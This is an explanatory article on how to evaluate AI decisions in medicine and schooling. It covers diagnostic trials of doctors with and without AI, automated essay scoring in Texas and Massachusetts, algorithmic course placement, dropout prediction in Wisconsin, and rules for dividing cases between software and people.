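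The averages also include cases in which doctors did worse after consulting the AI. Among doctors who answered before consulting it, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps then rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Everett and colleagues found that the doctors also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when it had not seen them first and 48% of the time when it had, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore withhold the doctor's answer from the software.

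*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists two more trials with all three arms, both from 2025. Goh and colleagues asked 92 physicians how to manage patients in five vignettes. McDuff and colleagues gave 20 physicians difficult published cases and counted how often the right disease appeared among their ten best guesses.

| Trial | Task | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
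|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Difficult diagnosis | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Everett and colleagues, 2026 | Diagnosis | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |

The rows use different measures, so scores are mainly comparable within a row. In every row, doctors did at least slightly better with AI than without it, but they never outperformed the AI alone. The gap between the last two columns ranges from less than one point to 16, which suggests that how doctors and software work together has a large effect.

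Pooling the trials doesn't yet give a firmer answer. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that qualified. In the two that gave a combined score for diagnosis and management, doctors with a model scored about 5 percentage points higher than doctors alone. But Wang and colleagues' predicted range for a new setting runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, which is too wide to predict whether a model would help. In studies that also tested the model alone, doctors with a model did not always do better than the model.

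### What a written case leaves out

Before anyone reads a vignette, somebody has talked to the patient, examined them, chosen the tests and left out whatever seemed irrelevant. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their trial did not assess this work. They add that models learn from text that often includes structured cases, which may give the models an advantage they would lose on a ward.

Some researchers have tried to include the work of gathering information about the patient, which other tests leave out. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes a study in which a Google system questioned actors playing patients and put the right diagnosis first in 78% of cases, against 66% for primary care physicians. The physicians had to type into an unfamiliar chat window and could not examine anyone. In another study, AI agents worked through a simulated hospital record and had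 to request investigations themselves. They requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, against 38.3% for physicians. But the researchers had generated the patients' side of the conversation from discharge summaries, which doctors write when they already know much of how the case turned out.

Hospitals might also delegate tasks other than diagnosis. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* reports that very few evaluations have tested whether models can write prescriptions or hold conversations with patients. A high diagnostic score is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can safely renew a prescription.

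Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, moved closer to practice by using the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. They used each record as it stood at three points: when the patient reached triage, saw an emergency physician, and was admitted to a ward or intensive care. OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians each listed likely diagnoses from the same text. Two other physicians scored the lists and could almost never tell which came from a machine.

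| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| With the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was widest at triage, when the least information was available. This is good evidence that its ability does not depend on tidy cases. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, says this in an article by Narang (2026), but adds that the result doesn't mean deploying the model would make a difference to patients.

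The two physicians worked from records, as the model did, and could not see how ill a patient looked. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency doctors spend much of their effort deciding who needs treatment first and where each patient should go, which a list of diagnoses does not settle. The study had no arm in which physicians used the model, so it can't show whether a physician's review would have raised or lowered the scores.

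The gap was much larger on the same paper's five management vignettes, where an earlier version of o1 scored 89% and physicians using conventional resources scored 34%. In a letter replying to the paper, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a physician argues that this difference can't be cleanly explained by the model being better. The emergency cases are the better guide, and the lead on those was between 3 and 20 points.

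### Trials with real patients

Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Kenya, has built a tool called AI Consult, which reads the notes as a clinician types them and warns of possible mistakes. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor to consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) covered about 40,000 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

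In a later randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the AI decision support tool, which by then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

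After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because patients seen with and without the tool were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the tool may have had no effect on this outcome. In absolute terms, the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

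The clinicians' notes did improve. A panel that reviewed 2,000 visits was more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) about a child who would have gone home without a referral if the tool hadn't flagged the case. A specialist later confirmed the diagnosis. Such cases can be real but too rare to change the overall failure rate, particularly in a clinic network that already audits its care closely.

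The trial had no machine-alone arm, but it provides rare evidence of how people handle good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious type of alert, and judged about 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought their choice was clinically justified in 28% of cases.

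*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study of 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, raises doubts about how far anyone can judge care from notes. Each worker saw a patient, drafted a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

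The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests gave mixed results. The revisions removed some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but added unneeded tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

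Abaluck and colleagues also checked whether the health workers had filtered out bad advice. They accepted about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that would bring their plan closer to the physician's. Giving the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded improved its advice but closed only a small part of the gap, so incomplete notes did not explain most of the problem.

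A reviewer who reads only the notes can't see what the health worker failed to ask, and may give credit for a plan that is merely better written. This weakens the result of the earlier Kenyan study, from 2025, which also relied on reviewers who read records after the visit. It weakens the vignette trials for much the same reason.

### Whether a reviewing doctor makes a better machine worse

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that a doctor should always make the final decision. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August, they argue that language models already rival or outperform physicians at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as the models improve and physicians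 lose practice. Once a machine is consistently better at a task, they say, a doctor who tries to correct its errors is likely to add more errors than they remove.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) relies heavily on the findings of Vaccaro and colleagues and proposes two reasons physicians might worsen AI's performance. One is algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The article reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found this aversion and that it is strongest among experts. The other is deskilling, which researchers have already reported among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI. The article also cites chess, where strong players once improved on a computer's moves but by 2017 no longer did.

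Whether a doctor's review reduces errors depends partly on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose a machine gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewing doctor corrects half of those errors but also wrongly overrules 2% of the 950 correct decisions. The review removes 25 errors and adds 19, so the total falls from 50 to 44. If a newer machine gets only 10 of 1,000 cases wrong and the doctor reviews in the same way, the review removes 5 errors and adds about 20, so the total rises from 10 to about 25.

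In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrules. Emanuel made the same point to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, with a machine that is right 99.9% of the time. A doctor who catches half of that machine's errors must wrongly overrule fewer than about one in 2,000 of its correct decisions, or the review does harm.

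The inequality counts all errors equally, but they are rarely equally serious. If the machine's errors are missed kidney problems and the doctor's are unnecessary blood tests, a hospital might accept several unnecessary tests to avoid one missed problem. Reviewers' habits can also change. Everett and colleagues brought doctors to within a few points of the AI by changing how the two worked together. The JAMA argument describes a real risk, and the Kenyan clinicians' handling of alerts suggests that it also exists outside laboratories. But a hospital would need to measure *e*, *c* and *f* for its own task before concluding that its reviewers do harm.

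The argument also assumes that the machine is better with real patients. Most of the cited evidence comes from simulated cases, as Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge, and some comparisons are lopsided. In one described by Medical Economics, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that the JAMA piece dismisses an unfavourable analysis because it relied on outdated models, although the models in its own evidence have also been superseded. Newer models probably strengthen the case on written tasks, but they can't supply symptoms that nobody recorded. Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where they think AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians and the two work best together. Trials of mammography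 software, however, have tested several ways of dividing the work.

Two of the four authors stand to gain if hospitals accept the argument. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a company that offers primary care online, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. These interests are a reason to check the evidence closely, though they don't make the reasoning wrong. The American Medical Association (AMA), which took the opposite side, represents the doctors whose work is in question.

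In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, AMA chief executive John Whyte told Axios that physicians have to be in the loop and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He also doubted that performing a diagnostic test counts as practising medicine. A framework that the AMA released that week, which Southwick quotes, makes physicians responsible for weighing competing risks and for decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances and goals.

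This reply mostly concerns how much of medicine the JAMA argument covers. It is somewhat persuasive for a choice between cancer treatments, but much less so for a narrow task such as checking whether a repeat prescription is still safe, because there the AMA would need to show that a physician's involvement improves the result. Whyte's remarks include no evidence that it does.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a response published by the University of California, San Francisco, Ranji criticises the evidence itself. Over decades of attempts to improve health care, Ranji argues, hospitals often got better at things they could measure, such as following a guideline, without patients doing any better. Most studies that favour AI rely on such measures. Ranji's example is the Kenyan trial, where documentation improved but treatment failure did not fall.

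That trial supports Ranji's general point well, but it doesn't refute the JAMA argument, because it tested clinicians with AI, not AI alone. Emanuel and colleagues could reply that, as they would predict, the clinicians disregarded a good deal of sound advice. Ranji could answer that nobody knows whether patients would have done better if the clinicians had followed it. Only a trial that included a machine-alone arm and measured real patients' health outcomes could settle the matter.

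Both sides want more evidence from real care. Emanuel told Southwick that the lack of a system for regulation, liability and payment is holding back tests in real clinics. Tests in primary care may also need to be very large, because deaths and hospital admissions are rare there. Agweyu and colleagues report calculations showing that detecting a modest difference in these outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients. Tasks with quick, measurable results are easier to study. Blood sugar readings can show within days whether an insulin dose is working, whereas the harm from a wrongly renewed prescription may take months to appear. In a 2023 trial that Medical Economics describes, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI system reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days under standard care.

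## Judging machine decisions about pupils

If one marker gives an essay a 3 and another gives it a 5, no later event and no test like a blood sugar reading can show which mark was correct. The ground truth for an essay mark is therefore usually another person's mark. Human judgment is sometimes the ground truth in medicine too, as when a panel of doctors decides which prescription renewals needed attention, but a clinic can at least check what happens to its patients afterward.

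Predictions about pupils raise a different problem, because schools make them so that somebody can step in. A school can find out whether a pupil dropped out, but not whether she would have done so without help. If the software flags a pupil and she graduates after a counsellor helps her, the records will show a false alarm, even if the help kept her in school. Decisions about courses are also hard to check, because nobody sees how a pupil would have done in a class she never took. When England cancelled its school exams in 2020 and used an algorithm to set grades, there were no exam results to compare the grades with.

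### Training a machine on human marks

Texas uses automated scoring for written answers on its state tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), which pupils take from third grade into high school. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) sets out how the state prepares its scoring engine for each question:

1. Pupils answer the new question in a field test that doesn't affect their results.
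2. Teachers and other educators agree on marks for a set of sample answers, which fix the boundaries between one score and the next.
3. Human markers study these samples, practise on others and must pass a qualifying round before they can mark.
4. Developers train the engine on field-test answers and the marks people gave them, so that it learns to reproduce human marking.
5. The agency compares the engine's marks with human marks on answers left out of the training. The engine must agree with people as often as they agree with one another, and its marks must have a similar spread.

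In the live test, the engine marks every answer first. People then mark about a quarter of the answers without seeing the engine's mark, and their mark is final. They get a random tenth of the answers as a check on the engine. They also get answers that look unusual, for instance because the vocabulary doesn't match anything in the training set, and answers the engine marked with low confidence, which often lie on the border between two scores.

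The agency's technical report, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, covers 9.7 million answers. The engine alone scored about 72% of them. Partway through the testing period, the developers retrained the engine on human marks from the random sample so that it would reflect how that year's pupils wrote. They then rescored everything. Some rules allowed no human review. For example, an essay of fewer than nine words automatically got zero.

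### Agreement and validity

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers to which the engine and a person give the same mark. This counts a one-point difference as just as bad as a five-point difference, so test developers also use quadratic weighted kappa. It squares the gap between each pair of marks, adds up the squares and compares the total with what chance would produce:

kappa = 1 − (sum of squared gaps) ÷ (sum expected if the same marks were paired at random)

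A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In an invented example, a person marks 100 essays from 0 to 2 and gives 25 zeros, 50 ones and 25 twos. Two engines each give as many zeros, ones and twos as the person did, but not always to the same essays.

| | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|
| Same mark as the person | 80 | 80 |
| One point apart | 20 | 0 |
| Two points apart | 0 | 20 |
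| Sum of squared gaps | 20 | 80 |
| Sum expected by chance | 100 | 100 |
| Kappa | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Both scoring engines match the human marker on 80% of essays, but engine B gives zeros to some of the best essays and top marks to some of the worst.

The Texas Education Agency concluded that the engine's marking met its standards on the random sample for every question in spring 2024. The engine did poorly on the answers for which it had reported low confidence, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that its confidence ratings can be used to pick out the answers that people should mark.

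A mark is valid if it supports what the school says about the pupil, for example that she can build an argument, and none of these figures establishes that. If human markers give too much credit for length, an engine trained on their marks will learn to do the same, and the two will agree closely on essays that both overrate. Pupils may also start to write for the machine. A teacher quoted in The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* tells pupils that AI will grade their state test essays, and recalls using AI to score a practice essay so that they could see that kind of feedback. If this encourages formulaic writing, retraining the engine on new human marks will help only if the markers notice such writing and mark it down.

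The pupil may also not have done the work. Yao (2026), in *What Does the Credential Still Certify?*, points out that a polished essay may reflect heavy use of AI, private coaching or legitimate help for a disability. An engine and a teacher could both correctly give the text full marks and still learn little about the pupil. Yao recommends deciding what the grade is meant to certify, then asking for evidence of it, such as a map of the sources or a short discussion of the revisions.

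In Yao's own research, four language models scored the published AI guidance of 30 universities against a written rubric, and Yao averaged their scores. Yao does not treat agreement between the models as validation, because they could share the same errors and no independent human coders had scored the documents. A school that asks several chatbots to mark the same essay should likewise not treat their agreement as confirmation that the mark is right.

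### Marking errors in Massachusetts and Texas

A scoring system can agree closely with people on average and still fail badly on a few essays. In 2025 a technical fault led to wrong scores on about 1,400 of the 750,000 essays in Massachusetts's state tests (Boston.com, *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, 2025). A teacher in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some pupils' scores didn't fit their essays. When the district's assistant superintendent re-marked three of them, two were off by one or two points, and the third, originally given zero out of seven, received six.

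People had also been marking 10% of the essays as a check. If that sample was random, about 140 of its roughly 75,000 essays would have had faulty scores. An error that affects one essay in 500 barely changes the average rate of agreement, so people who check only the average can easily miss it. It helped that the teacher knew what these pupils could do, and that the state sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report problems. The testing contractor fixed the fault by early August, before families usually get their full reports in the autumn.

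In Texas, the dispute is mostly about ordinary marks. After the first round of computer scoring, critics objected to a spike in zeros, which officials attributed to other causes, including the large number of pupils retaking the exam. Menchaca (2026) reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that requests to re-mark written answers on the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. People do all the re-marking, and in 2026 they raised more than 13,300 scores.

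Computers had given 58% of the scores that went up and people the other 42%, although people mark only about a quarter of the answers. Human marks therefore seem to have been overrepresented among the corrections. That doesn't prove that the engine marks better, since people get many of the hardest answers and districts choose which scores to dispute. But it does suggest that much of the trouble comes from borderline answers on which any two readers might disagree.

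The success rate of these requests is a poor guide to how often marks are wrong overall, because each district had its own way of choosing which tests to send. Dallas sent in more than 5,100 tests, and 34% came back with a higher score. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) reports that one district near San Antonio had 144 of 597 scores change, while another, Northside, submitted 60 tests and saw three reach a higher performance level. Statewide, fewer than 0.5% of open-ended reading answers had their scores changed, but this isn't an error rate either, because most were never re-marked.

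A change of a point or two can decide whether a pupil graduates or needs extra lessons, and it feeds into the A-to-F ratings that Texas gives its schools and districts. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reported that ratings rose in 11 districts after re-marking in 2026. A district pays $50 for each request that doesn't change the score, so districts with money and staff to analyse their results can get more second readings. Huq's worry that appeals favour people with more resources applies here to districts as well as families.

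Texas has partly dealt with this by re-marking essays, without waiting for a request, when a pupil is one point short of the next level. State law requires this from the 2027–28 school year, but the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* announced an early start in December 2025. In Northside, the process covered 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8. It reaches pupils whose schools would never have asked for a second marking but leaves out those who only just cleared a boundary, so it will tend to raise results even if the first marks were fair on average.

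Having people mark everything would not remove this kind of disagreement. It would also delay results and, by the state's estimate, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, or about $5 or $6 for each of the 3.2 million pupils who took the reading tests. It would be better to have people re-mark essays that fall just above or below a score boundary and look into scores that a teacher finds implausible.

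### Placing students in courses

Many American colleges test new students and send those with low scores to remedial courses, which cost money but earn no credit towards a degree. In *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez (2024) compared the usual placement test with an algorithm at seven community colleges in New York State. The colleges admitted anyone who had finished high school or an equivalent, so the decision was which course a student would start in.

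For each college and subject, the researchers built a simple algorithm that used past students' records to estimate a new student's chance of getting at least a C in the college-level course. The main inputs were high school grades and, at most of the colleges, placement test scores. The algorithm also used details such as the time since leaving school. Faculty then chose the lowest chance of success they would accept, generally setting it to keep pass rates the same, and software placed each student accordingly.

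Between 2016 and 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 12,526 students to placement by the test or by the algorithm. Neither the students nor their instructors knew which method had been used. The algorithm's placements differed from the test's for 23% of placements in maths and 55% in English, and most of the changes moved students to a higher-level course.

| Effect of the algorithm in the first term, in percentage points | Maths | English |
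|---|---|---|
| Placed in a college-level course | +6.6 | +32 |
| Enrolled in one | +2.6 | +14 |
| Passed one | +1.9 | +7 |

Students placed by the algorithm saved about $150 each and attempted 1.1 fewer remedial credits than students placed by the test alone, who attempted 3.5 on average. The algorithm group passed 63% of the college-level credits they attempted, almost the same as the other group's 64%. This is good evidence that the algorithm placed students better than the test alone. The experiment had no group placed by an adviser who had talked to the student, so it can't show whether the algorithm would place students better than an adviser would.

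It did allow a check that schools can rarely make. Software trained on past records has results only for students who were allowed to take the course. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and the invented school that uses software to choose its advanced maths class has it too. At one of the seven colleges, however, nearly every student qualified for the college-level course under at least one of the two systems, so the researchers could see how students did even when the test would have kept them out. In English, a model built only on students the test had let in had almost twice the prediction error of a model without that restriction. In maths, the restriction made hardly any difference. A school that has only its own admissions records can't tell how much the problem affects its predictions.

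Bergman and colleagues also studied fairness at the same college. Among students equally likely to pass college maths, the test was at least 15 percentage points less likely to place Black students in the course than white students. With the algorithm, the gap was 6 to 7 points.

The longer follow-up complicates the result. Kopko and Daniels (2023), in *The Long-Term Effects of Multiple Measures Assessment at SUNY Community Colleges*, tracked students for nine terms and focused on those whom the two systems would place differently. Of the students whom the algorithm moved up in maths, 48% completed a college-level maths course with at least a C, compared with 39% of similar students who stayed in remedial classes. But students whom it moved down did worse than similar students who were not moved down. Their completion rates were 40% against 45% in maths and 39% against 45% in English, though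 these differences are less certain. If the algorithm had correctly identified students who needed remedial teaching, they should have benefited from it. Kopko and Daniels conclude that access to the college-level course mattered more than accurate placement.

Yet the algorithm was more accurate at predicting who would pass the college-level course. Students whom only the algorithm would have admitted passed at rates at least 10 percentage points higher than students whom only the test would have admitted. The two findings are compatible because the algorithm did not predict who would gain from taking a remedial course first. A student with a 40% chance of passing may be even less likely to complete the college-level course if they take remedial classes first.

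Bergman and colleagues therefore also estimated which course would help each student earn more credits. Only about 10% of students in maths and 6% in English seemed to benefit from remedial classes, so an algorithm built to maximise credits would send almost everyone straight to the college-level course. According to Inside Higher Ed, a larger analysis of 29,999 students at 12 colleges in three states also recommends that colleges consider placing more students directly in college-level courses. A college could do this by lowering its requirements, without buying software.

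### Predicting who will drop out

Early warning systems estimate each pupil's risk of dropping out so that staff can help the pupils who need it most. In a hypothetical district of 10,000 pupils, 8% will drop out if nobody intervenes. The district's software flags 70% of the pupils who would drop out and 10% of those who would not.

| | Would drop out | Would stay |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 560 | 920 |
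| Not flagged | 240 | 8,280 |

The software flags 1,480 pupils, but only 38% of the flags are right. Most pupils stay in school, so wrongly flagging even 10% of them produces more false alarms than there are pupils who would leave. The 920 false alarms take some staff time and probably do little harm if a flag leads to a friendly talk with a counsellor, but they are a serious problem if it keeps a pupil out of a demanding course.

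Real predictions made early in a child's schooling can be much weaker. *Machine Learning Predicts Upper Secondary Education Dropout* (2024) describes a model that used data up to sixth grade and had a sensitivity and specificity of 59%. In the invented district, that model would flag 4,244 pupils, of whom about 11% would drop out, hardly better than the 8% among pupils flagged at random.

The district would also struggle to check its software after acting on the flags, since its actions can change which pupils drop out. Suppose counsellors persuade half of the 560 correctly flagged pupils to stay. Because the help worked, the records will show 280 dropouts among the 1,480 flagged pupils, and the flags will appear to be right only 19% of the time. If instead nobody helps, and teachers' low expectations of flagged pupils drive out 92 of the 920 who would have stayed, those 92 will count as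 correct predictions and the apparent figure will rise to 44%.

Wisconsin ran a system of this kind, the Dropout Early Warning System, from 2012 to 2023. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined its predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders. The system used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, family income, race and the make-up of the school, to rate each pupil as low, moderate or high risk. About 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, against 83% at moderate risk and just under 70% at high risk. Given one pupil who graduated on time and one who didn't, the system ranked the second as riskier about 80% of the time.

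Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the label changed anything by comparing pupils whose scores fell just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. These pupils were nearly alike, but the state recommended that schools deal with the high-risk group first. The high-risk label seemed to raise the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points. The confidence interval ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 12, so the label may have had no effect. The comparison also doesn't measure the label's effect on pupils far from the line, whom schools might have found easier or harder to help.

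Schools may not have known what to do with a high-risk label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave them no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores. The state also did not systematically record what help pupils received, so it is hard to tell whether the help was ineffective or was never given. Trials elsewhere were not much more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues describe one in 73 Midwestern schools, where early warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no detectable effect on the other outcomes, such as suspensions or low grades.

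The scores also differed by race among pupils with the same chance of graduating on time, which the system's overall accuracy did not show. When that chance was 80%, the system underestimated it for both groups, giving white pupils a score of about 35% and other pupils about 60%. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would have reached white pupils before others who were at equal risk.

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether Wisconsin needed individual predictions at all. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Adding test scores and other personal details to information about a pupil's school and district improved the predictions only slightly. The researchers argue that directing help to whole schools would have raised graduation at least as much, at lower cost and with less personal data. It would also have avoided labelling individual children. A former pupil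 quoted in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) said that listing children as high risk meant "you're not even giving them a chance".

Perdomo and colleagues' argument assumes that the available help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. That may be reasonable for smaller classes or better-funded schools, but it is less plausible for help with a particular problem, such as a bereavement, where staff need to know which pupil to approach. They also warn against applying the result to places with different patterns of segregation, such as New York City.

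### How sure the machine is about one pupil

A teacher who gets a warning about one pupil needs to know how far to trust that warning. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, give the example of software that predicts who will fail a physics exam. Its predictions are correct for 93% of 1,000 students, but it misses 20 of the 50 who fail, and only 37.5% of its warnings are correct. These are averages, and the predictions may be far more certain for some students than for others. Kieser and colleagues argue that developers should measure and report the uncertainty of each decision, and that AI should generally not make high-impact decisions when the uncertainty is high. If the software predicts a pass but the prediction is uncertain, the teacher should look more closely at that student.

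It is sensible for software to state its uncertainty, but a school can't check that figure on one pupil. She either passes or fails, and both are possible whether the software gave her a 60% or a 90% chance. The school can only check whether the probabilities are calibrated across many pupils, and it needs to check this separately for different kinds of pupil. In Wisconsin, scores of 35% and 60% could mean the same real chance of graduating, so a teacher who trusted them would have wrongly thought one pupil was more at risk than the other.

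How a school should handle an uncertain case depends on the decision. A second reader can settle a doubtful essay mark with fairly little work, so software can reasonably mark the clearer essays if people also re-mark a random sample and teachers see the scores before they become final. A doubtful course placement can't be settled this way. But at the New York colleges, keeping students out of the harder course generally did more harm than letting them in, so a college could let software admit students and leave any refusal to a person. A doubtful dropout warning is a good enough reason for a counsellor to talk to the pupil, who may explain something that isn't in the records, but not for software to move her to an easier class.

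## Dividing cases between the machine and the person

Texas has people re-mark the answers on which its scoring engine has low confidence. Researchers call this selective automation, in which the machine decides the cases where its confidence is high and defers the rest to people. A hospital or school can then divide a task between people and software instead of giving it all to one. But the institution also needs to know how well people handle the deferred cases. If a doctor is more likely than the software to get a difficult request wrong, deferring it takes up the doctor's time and adds errors.

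### Comparing machine and person case by case

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper they revised in August 2026, offer a way to decide where the line should fall. Their method is for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a prescription is safe to renew, and it uses two quantities:

- *x* is the machine's calibrated probability that the answer is yes.
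- *V*(*x*) is the chance that a person who has been shown *x* gets the case right.

If *x* is above 0.5, the machine's best answer is yes, and it will be right with probability *x*. If *x* is below 0.5, its best answer is no, and it will be right with probability 1 − *x*. Deciding alone, the machine is therefore right with whichever of these probabilities is larger. A person deciding the same case is right with probability *V*(*x*). To get as many cases right as possible, the institution should automate a case when

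max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

and give it to a person otherwise. The values below are invented, for a clinic where *x* is the probability that a renewal is safe.

| *x* | Machine alone is right | Doctor shown *x* is right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 88% | Automate (renew) |
| 0.60 | 60% | 72% | Defer |
| 0.30 | 70% | 74% | Defer |
| 0.04 | 96% | 90% | Automate (refuse) |

In 100 requests like the one in the top row, the machine makes 5 mistakes and the doctor 12. In 100 requests with an *x* of 0.60, the machine makes 40 and the doctor 28.

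In the top row, a doctor who sees 0.95 could match the machine by agreeing with it every time. Agarwal and colleagues point out that someone who correctly combined the machine's estimate with their own knowledge would never do worse than the machine. Accuracy would then give no reason to automate anything. Automation improves accuracy only where people overrule good estimates for poor reasons, so the clinic has to measure how often its own doctors do that.

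A hospital can measure how doctors' accuracy varies with the machine's estimate by showing them the estimate on every case for a while, finding out which decisions were right, and working out their accuracy separately for cases near 0.1, near 0.2 and so on. It doesn't need to know why the doctors make mistakes.

The rule so far treats the doctor's time as free. To include it, the clinic can divide the cost of one review by the amount it would pay to avoid one wrong decision, and call the result *k*. A case should then go to a doctor only if

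*V*(*x*) − max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *k*

Suppose a review costs $6 and the clinic would pay $100 to avoid an error, so *k* is 0.06. The request at 0.60 still goes to a doctor, who improves the chance of a right answer by 0.12. At 0.30 the improvement is only 0.04, so review would cost $150 for each error avoided. That is more than the clinic would pay, so the machine should decide. The rule treats a wrongful renewal and a wrongful refusal as equally bad, and a clinic that disagrees has to weight them differently before it sets the threshold.

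### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method in 2024 by asking American adults whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, and could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. But the two did well on different statements, so it can still matter who decides.

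| GPT-4o's probability that the statement is true | GPT-4o alone is right | Person shown the probability is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

People did better when the probability was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range. The researchers used these results to design five policies and predict how each would perform. They then tested all five on 2,000 new participants, who judged eight statements under each. The times below are averages over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

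| Policy | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases; people decide the rest and see the estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Automate confident cases; people decide the rest without the estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see only a low, middling or high estimate | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the exact estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
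| People decide everything without an estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The best policy beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points. It beat showing people the estimate on every statement by 2.6 points and took less than half as much human time. All five results were within 1.6 points of the predictions, which is good evidence that an institution can measure *V*(*x*) once and use it to compare arrangements it hasn't tried.

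Showing people GPT-4o's estimate on deferred statements added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Almost all the benefit came from dividing the statements between GPT-4o and people. This makes sense, because GPT-4o's estimates carried little information about the deferred statements.

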